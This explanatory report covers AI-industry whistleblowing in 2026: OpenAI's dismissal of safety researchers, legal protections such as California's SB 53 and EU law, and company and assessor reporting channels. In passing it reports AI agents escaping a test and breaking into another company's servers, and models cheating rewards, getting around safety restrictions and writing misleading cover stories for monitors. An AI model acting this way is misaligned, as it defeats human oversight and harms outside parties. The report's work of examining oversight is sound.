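OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang a few days before the hearing. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another AI company's servers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

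On 8 October the three sent a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they also published, answering the charge that they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied being the source of a September article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's newest model, and that they denied any improper dealings with METR.

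Each of them described a different explanation from OpenAI:

- **Korbak** said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and the letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
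- **Wang** said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She had needed access to the account for recruiting, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it had failed to do. She said she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what any of the researchers had done.

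The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and both men accept that they talked to outsiders. OpenAI could have given Korbak permission to speak to METR and still objected to something he shared. The company's instructions and his messages would probably settle this, but neither side has published them. An employer may have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but OpenAI's silence leaves its remaining staff unable to tell which conversations could get them fired.

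The researchers said this was already happening. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak" and damaging a culture in which employees had disagreed openly. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

OpenAI's president signed the White House accord two days before the dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that the company had therefore promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. The three writers are not neutral, since Koch and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and Turner is a former insider. Their argument also depends on the researchers' account of why OpenAI dismissed them, which the company disputes.

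The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict its access, but so far it has not. In mid-November the company named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with employee-like access under an agreed scope. The chilling effect is harder to judge. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's safeguards under his own name that autumn, but he had already resigned.

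### The Axios sources

On 24 November Axios published the largest collection of insider testimony so far, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. They disagreed about whether the problems could be fixed.

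The sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. Both companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had hoped to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

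OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied the main claims. Anthropic's reply also raised a problem with using the strongest models only internally, because some of the summer's worst incidents had involved unreleased models.

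Several people saying similar things is better evidence than one, provided they saw the problems independently. Readers can't tell whether these sources did, or whether many were repeating what they had heard from the same colleagues. Some of those describing the debate did not work at either company. Public evidence supports part of their account. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, so the companies clearly had stronger models than the public could use. The claims about hidden reasoning are much harder to check because Axios published no test results showing how often it happened or how serious it was.

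### What can testimony do without documents?

Coxon's posts spread overnight and led current employees to say openly what they believed, neither of which a leaked file might have done. The *Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, spent four months preparing its first story from Haugen's documents. If Coxon had leaked messages in which Hubinger privately estimated the risk of extinction, Anthropic could have said the messages lacked context, and reporters would probably have spent days covering how Coxon got them. Hubinger might also have been less willing to agree with Coxon in public.

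Testimony can also explain why people act as they do. A training schedule may show that a company is moving quickly, but Coxon could say that his colleagues kept going because they thought a less careful competitor would overtake them. Legislators need to know this to judge whether a company would slow down by choice.

Documents are more effective when the dispute is about what a company did. A legislator could answer Coxon's prediction by saying he was wrong, but Altman could not dispute documents bearing his own signature. The exit agreements were also unusually safe to publish because departing employees had routinely received copies when they left, and the terms contained nothing that would help a competitor or a hacker. A record of how a model escaped from a test might be equally convincing, but it could also show others how to reproduce the escape.

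Some of the strongest evidence in 2026 came from organizations outside OpenAI rather than from a whistleblower. Farrell reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, calling the company a public nuisance. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in itself, and METR had published a detailed report on it in August, so the state had an identifiable victim and an outside investigation to rely on. The Axios sources described models that had not left the companies, so outsiders had no comparable evidence. A few dated test results, with the dangerous details removed, would have let independent researchers judge how serious the problem was, but OpenAI or Anthropic could have traced them to an employee more easily than they could trace an interview.

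## How far does the law protect a frontier-AI insider?

US law gives a frontier-AI insider reasonable protection for reporting a violation of the law to the government. Whether it protects a warning about something dangerous but legal depends on the state, the person's job and the size of the danger. It protects almost no private-sector employees who go to the press.

Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason not forbidden by a statute, contract or court-made rule. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, including railways and food processing, but not for AI. Courts in many states also stop employers from dismissing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this rule depends so much on the facts and the court that even a lawyer often can't predict whether it will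 help.

### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an imaginary AI company. Its internal tests show that a new model can, with some manipulation, plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that staff think users can easily get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee tells a government agency in confidence, and the company fires the employee. Writing in mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted the employee could win in court, because it was unclear whether the company had broken any law.

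Federal employees have a broader right, because the Whistleblower Protection Act lets them report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. A federal appeals court explained this standard in 2010 in the case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. Judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

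Concrete warnings are more likely to meet this test. A warning that a model had failed a safety evaluation, when the company plans to release it next week, would have a good chance. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would raise harder questions about likelihood and timing.

### What SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap for employees of companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples. The list is probably longer now, although companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train a model.

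The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include thefts of model weights that cause harm, losses of control that injure or kill someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

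LawAI thinks the law probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but the wording is open to dispute. A broad reading includes everyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading includes only the safety team, or even just the members who work on catastrophic risks. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might well not have been covered.

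A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has obeyed every law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly:

- **Scale:** the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- **One event:** all of that harm must come from a single incident.
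- **Cause:** the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

All of a developer's California employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, because the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of any illegal conduct. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that quietly drops a test it promised to run may therefore be breaking the law, and its staff can safely report this. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

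The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would now have a better case for reporting the false statements if they concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own framework. The danger itself would still not qualify, because people would be directing the cyberattacks and the expected damage is far below $1 billion.

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, would probably count as a covered employee, but SB 53 would not protect him for giving information to METR, whatever the danger.

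### What an employee can win under SB 53

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

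The employee can also ask a judge to block the punishment while the case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues. An order blocking the punishment stays in force during an appeal. It could matter more than a payment years later, because a researcher who has lost access to the company's systems can no longer see whether anyone fixed the problem.

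SB 53 also bans contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting process, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. LawAI found the law inconsistent, because an employee needs only good faith to use the internal process but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" the report. Someone who makes an honest but poorly supported report could therefore follow the company's procedure and still have no claim if a manager identifies and dismisses them.

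The fine for retaliation is small. California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for it, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law because its remedies are unclear, it doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and it sets no proper time limit for suing. LawAI, however, expects the usual remedies under California's Labor Code, including damages, to apply. Courts will have to settle the question, but an employee who reports a violation as well as a danger can avoid much of the uncertainty by also suing under the general law.

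### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators limited the new protection to employees in safety roles and narrowed the list of dangers they could report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough. The Signals Network, a support organisation that had backed an early draft, also objected to the narrower scope.

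Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not remember the details of the late changes. He called the law a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave a fuller defence, saying that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and exposing trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely. It isn't clear who asked for each change. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists TechNet, a technology trade group, among those opposing the bill unless it was amended.

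The critics are right that the amendments excluded many people who could notice a danger, especially contractors who test models. But lowering the threshold for harm strengthened the bill. LawAI described an earlier draft that applied only to risks to more than 100 people, twice the final threshold.

SB 53 protects reports of a danger from a foreseeable risk, so covered employees can give warnings before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press also overstates the law's limits when it lists such warnings as unprotected. Most of the law's critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but that list determines who counts as a covered employee and what companies must report to the state, and it doesn't limit what covered employees may report.

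### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

For most frontier-AI staff, the broadest protection comes from section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It protects employees in any industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with the power to investigate, and can also testify to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. According to a California State Senate committee analysis, employers may not adopt rules that prevent such disclosures. If a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, California law now presumes retaliation unless the company can show otherwise.

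New York's Labor Law 740 protects reports of dangers that break no law and covers genuine independent contractors, while California's section 1102.5 does neither. An employee, former employee or individual contractor in New York can report anything they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. They must usually try to tell the employer first, but can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious or if they expect a manager to destroy evidence. Protected recipients include elected local councils, so a worker based in New York could describe such a danger at a City Council hearing.

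New York's RAISE Act relies on this existing law instead of creating a separate class of protected AI workers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and employees will then be able to report violations of the legal duties it adds. Illinois also protects good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers. But most frontier researchers work in California, where a New York statute is unlikely to help them.

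### Securities law and stock-market listings

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of SEC rules. They must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, and can win their jobs back, along with lost pay and other damages. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they don't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the punishment.

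Many claims have failed because of narrow readings of who counts as an employee. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's private contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014).

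The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to reports about private companies, because they can defraud investors. It protects only people who report to the SEC, but it offers them double back pay and a reward of 10% to 30% of penalties that exceed $1 million. By mid-2025 the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from obstructing reports to the agency, including through NDAs. The SEC can penalise a company for a contract that breaks this rule, even if the contract has never silenced anyone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the agency brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for exit agreements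 that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI's critics alleged that its agreements contained the same term. The rule doesn't protect warnings to other agencies or about matters unrelated to securities law.

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a company once it has registered its shares with the SEC or has to file regular reports. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, which does not by itself bring them under the law.

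A stock market listing would give employees of OpenAI or Anthropic more places to report fraud, including Congress and their own managers. The company would also make many more statements to investors, and a false one about safety could support a complaint to the SEC much like Haugen's. But a listing would do little for an employee whose company had described a danger honestly and gone ahead anyway.

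### Trade secrets and NDAs

An employee of an AI company can face a lawsuit or criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity covers an employee who gives a lawyer internal evidence that the company lied to regulators, but not one who gives the same evidence to a journalist. It also doesn't clearly protect an employee who discloses trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law.

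The immunity doesn't always prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was immune, but a federal judge in Massachusetts let the case continue because the court did not yet have the facts needed to show this. An employee would be wise to speak to a lawyer before copying anything and to take no more than their disclosure requires.

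The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so a company may still claim that the employee broke an NDA. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against genuine whistleblowers, and SB 53 and section 1102.5 limit them in California. But the threat of a lawsuit can deter someone who would win. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this.

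### Companies with federal contracts

A law for employees of federal contractors that took effect in 2013 may also protect frontier-AI staff. It protects reports of waste, abuse and illegality connected with a federal contract, and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A similar law covers Defense Department contractors. The department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

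As written, these laws nearly fill the gap that Bullock and Arnold described. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The text does not expressly require the danger to involve the contract, but an employer would probably argue that it must. No known court decision applies these laws to an AI company's commercial models. Separate rules apply to intelligence work.

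A bill to strengthen protections for federal contractors, S. 4631, is close to passing. It would protect them even when a federal official orders the retaliation. Senator Gary Peters's bill was on the House schedule for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026). The House appeared to approve it by voice vote that day, but postponed the final vote after a member pointed out that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

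### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which since 2 August 2026 have included the AI Act. The directive covers more people than any of the American laws, including contractors, unpaid trainees, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its actions. Workers can't sign these rights away, so an NDA can't override them.

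The directive protects reports of breaches of the law, so in Europe too, an insider who reports a danger that isn't illegal may not be protected. This gap is narrower there because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Releasing a model after a failed safety test could break that duty. The directive also covers conduct that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules.

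Under certain conditions, the directive also protects someone who goes public. They can do so after reporting to an authority, with or without an internal report first, if they have received no appropriate response within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or
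- reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or have little chance of working, for example because someone might destroy evidence or the authority might be colluding with the company.

In either case, they must also have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. An engineer in Dublin who learns that a company is about to release a model that breaks the AI Act and could help people build a biological weapon would have a good argument for going straight to a journalist. An engineer in San Francisco with the same information couldn't rely on that argument, because a European court would have little power to reverse a dismissal in California.

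Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. Workers who go to the press must also not act for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Fewer conditions apply when the problem is exceptionally serious. Any part of a contract that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

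### Pending proposals

None of the American proposals below is known to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect reports of AI dangers, security weaknesses and violations of federal law | Introduced in both chambers in May 2025 |
| Defence-bill amendment | Add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill | Introduced in June 2026; defence bill unfinished in late November |
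| Great American AI Act | Include whistleblower protections in a much broader AI law | Bipartisan draft in August 2026 |
| New York City reward pilot | Pay whistleblowers a share of penalties the city recovers from AI companies | Before the council in late October 2026 |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect frontier-AI employees and independent contractors nationwide under a version of the federal "substantial and specific danger" standard. They could report to a supervisor, a federal agency or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and would usually have six years to act. The company could not force the case into private arbitration, as Meta did with Sarah Wynn-Williams, or use an NDA to remove these rights.

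Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered the defence-bill amendment because Congress passes that bill almost every year. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. It isn't clear whether either version includes the whistleblower text, and negotiators can still add or remove provisions.

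Gitau and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but object to how it covers dangers. The Act protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, whereas the law for federal employees protects reports of the danger itself. Employees would therefore have to show that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost anything it had done. This flaw could undermine the Act's main purpose, but legislators could fix it by deleting a few words.

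The Act would also protect reports of federal violations, but not state ones. A researcher who told California's attorney general that a company had violated SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the same facts showed a federal violation or a serious enough danger.

Unpaid testers are another gap. The Act covers a company's employees and contractors, but outside researchers often test models under agreements that don't pay them. METR's embedded assessors at OpenAI may see as much as an employee, but it's doubtful they would have a claim if the company cut off their access for reporting a problem to Congress. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access under a written agreement. Academics who test public models without permission would still have no protection.

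Employees may also be unable to recover lost shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data putting median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They think the Act would probably let an employee recover vested shares reclaimed by the company. It is less certain that "back pay" includes unvested shares, and a recent California decision, *Shah v. Skillz*, held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues would name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation. They also point out that staff at private companies often depend on employer-organised sales to cash in their shares, so a company can apply pressure without dismissing anyone.

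SB 53 also has a clause on equity, but it only stops a fall in the value of shares from counting towards the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The clause does not protect an employee whose company cancels their shares.

Critics also want stronger limits on NDAs. The Act would make an NDA unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report, but would not punish a company for using one to frighten staff into silence. Sayidali and colleagues would ban this with a provision modelled on Rule 21F-17. This would probably help the most people, since it would also cover those who never report anything and so never need to sue.

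New York City's proposed pilot would pay whistleblowers rewards, whereas the federal Act provides money only as compensation for retaliation. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said in a statement quoted by Chen that whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard". The rewards would come out of penalties, so the council would also need to pass enforceable rules for AI companies. Tomkowitz objects that several of the council's bills would require companies to meet standards that regulators have not yet written.

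### The case for narrower protection

Companies have a legitimate reason to fear broad whistleblower laws. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights or research secrets by hiring one of its employees. Public disclosure could also be dangerous if it helped criminals or foreign governments reproduce a harmful capability.

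These are good arguments against protecting people who publish technical details, but they are weaker against letting more people report in confidence, which is what SB 53's critics mainly want. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a failed test gives nothing to a competitor, and SB 53 keeps reports from covered employees out of public records. The proposal by Gitau and colleagues to protect some public disclosures raises more serious security concerns. It would exclude classified information, but the design of a dangerous model is usually not classified.

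Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, argues that employees could use the law as a "layoff shield". Someone who expected to lose their job could file a weak report, ask a judge for an order and delay the dismissal for months. The article is right that the standard for an order is low and that a company can't suspend the order by appealing. But the final law lets companies discipline or dismiss people for unrelated conduct, and the employee still needs reasonable cause to believe the report. No AI employee is publicly known to have used the law this way.

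The newsletter also predicts that the quarterly summaries for directors would become evidence in lawsuits, so companies would write them to protect themselves rather than to improve safety. Meta's treatment of its research after 2021 makes this plausible. But without written summaries, directors could more easily claim that nobody told them about a problem. Sending routine reports to a board committee, as the newsletter suggests, would reduce the paperwork and still leave some directors responsible for reading them.

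Mistaken reports can also do harm, since an investigation takes time and could delay a useful product. Every law described here protects at least some honest mistakes, because even a careful employee may not know what colleagues have already done about a problem. Requiring certainty would silence many of the people who notice a danger early. A confidential report to an office with enough technical staff limits the harm, because the staff can check the claim before anyone outside hears it.

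## Who could receive an AI insider's report and act on it?

A legally protected report achieves little if the recipient can't check it or act on it. Four things matter in any recipient: whether it can take a report in confidence, whether its staff understand frontier AI, whether it can force a company to hand over information or change course, and how fast it has acted in the past.

No recipient available in December 2026 does well on all four. The companies have the most knowledge and can act fastest, but they would be judging themselves. Among outsiders, the EU's AI Office has the strongest powers over AI models, but California's attorney general has done more with its powers.

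| Recipient | Confidential report | Understands frontier AI | Power to compel | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Anonymous channels at OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Full control of its own models | Can act the same day; no published record |
| Embedded assessors | Very limited at OpenAI | Yes | None | METR reported within three weeks at Anthropic |
| California attorney general | Yes | Probably needs outside help | Subpoenas, lawsuits, fines | Sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in |
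| California Office of Emergency Services | Weaker | Unproven | No power to fine | Too early to judge |
| EU AI Office | Anonymous online tool | Specialist staff | Documents, model access, fines, market withdrawal | Full powers only since August 2026 |
| SEC | Yes, including anonymous tips | Finance rather than AI | Subpoenas, penalties | Often years |
| Congressional committee | Depends on members and staff | Varies | Subpoenas | Hearings in weeks, laws in years |

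### Company whistleblowing policies

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier-AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The current version, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report misconduct (a breach of the law or company policy) or an "AI safety concern" (any good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm). Either can go to the Compliance team or through an anonymous Integrity Line, which lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report.

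OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to reply within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it. Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

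A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release could therefore learn only that the right executives had already decided to release it. Compliance also helps investigate misconduct, including unauthorised disclosures to outsiders. Someone who has already discussed a problem with an outside safety group would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it to Compliance, especially after the October dismissals.

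The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support organisation led by Karl Koch, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its earlier policy for raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier-AI company. But AIWI found no right of appeal, and no way for employees who disagree with the outcome to take their concern directly to the board committee.

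Anthropic's published policy is much narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic tests and secures increasingly capable models. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the policy seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations too. Under rules Anthropic adopted in October 2024, reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, and a report about that executive can go to the board.

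Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. Unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Jacob Coxon's main objection was that competition was pushing companies to move too fast, which would have been hard to report as a breach of the scaling policy. He could have raised it in the forum, but his colleagues already knew about the problem.

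Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business) had not published their policies when AIWI checked in January 2026, so outsiders can't compare who investigates reports or when the board hears about them. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there would also want to know how xAI treats employees who raise concerns.

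Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so they must let employees complain confidentially to a board committee about accounting and auditing, but this requirement doesn't cover complaints about dangerous models.

According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, none of these five companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives, what happens to them or how many whistleblowers later leave. Other industries are more open. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Publishing the number of reports would reveal no trade secrets, but a low number could mean either that a company has few problems or that employees don't trust the channel.

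Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their employer's reporting system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI is campaigning for these companies to publish their policies, and it gives no figures for how common these views were, so the interviews show that some insiders distrust the systems but not how widespread the distrust is.

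### The channel SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and anything it has done in response. It must also send officers and directors quarterly reports that include its responses, but these don't go to any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

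Under these rules, a manager can't bury a report indefinitely, because the directors must receive it, and the employee learns fairly soon whether the company is doing anything about it. But SB 53 doesn't require an independent investigator or specify what directors must do with the reports. A company could also release a model before its board sees the warning, because a quarter is a long time in AI development.

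OpenAI's January policy did not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. AIWI notes that the company may provide both anyway. If so, it should tell its staff, because someone deciding whether to report needs to know what will happen afterward.

### METR at Anthropic

Embedded assessors can understand a technical warning without a long explanation, and they can sometimes test it themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR embedded access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require limited redactions.

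Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to tell readers about the redactions and explain which findings depended on the removed evidence.

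Anthropic had stronger powers over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have blocked publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to reveal. Assessors with deeper access see more that a company wants to protect, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an assessor's independence.

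METR's independence has other limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. The first objection is more serious because bank supervisors get their powers from the law, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay.

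Amodei's original pledge gave embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents, so METR would be a natural place for an employee to take evidence that Anthropic had hidden one. METR could investigate and perhaps publish a finding, but it couldn't order Anthropic to do anything. The employee would also need to know whether they were authorised to talk to METR, since SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

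### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The programme the company announced in November is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different task:

- **Apollo Research** is studying whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
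- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed during its largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce** is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** is analysing what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published rules on talking to staff. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may speak to the team. If anyone else approaches, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unapproved employee therefore can't make a confidential report to Apollo.

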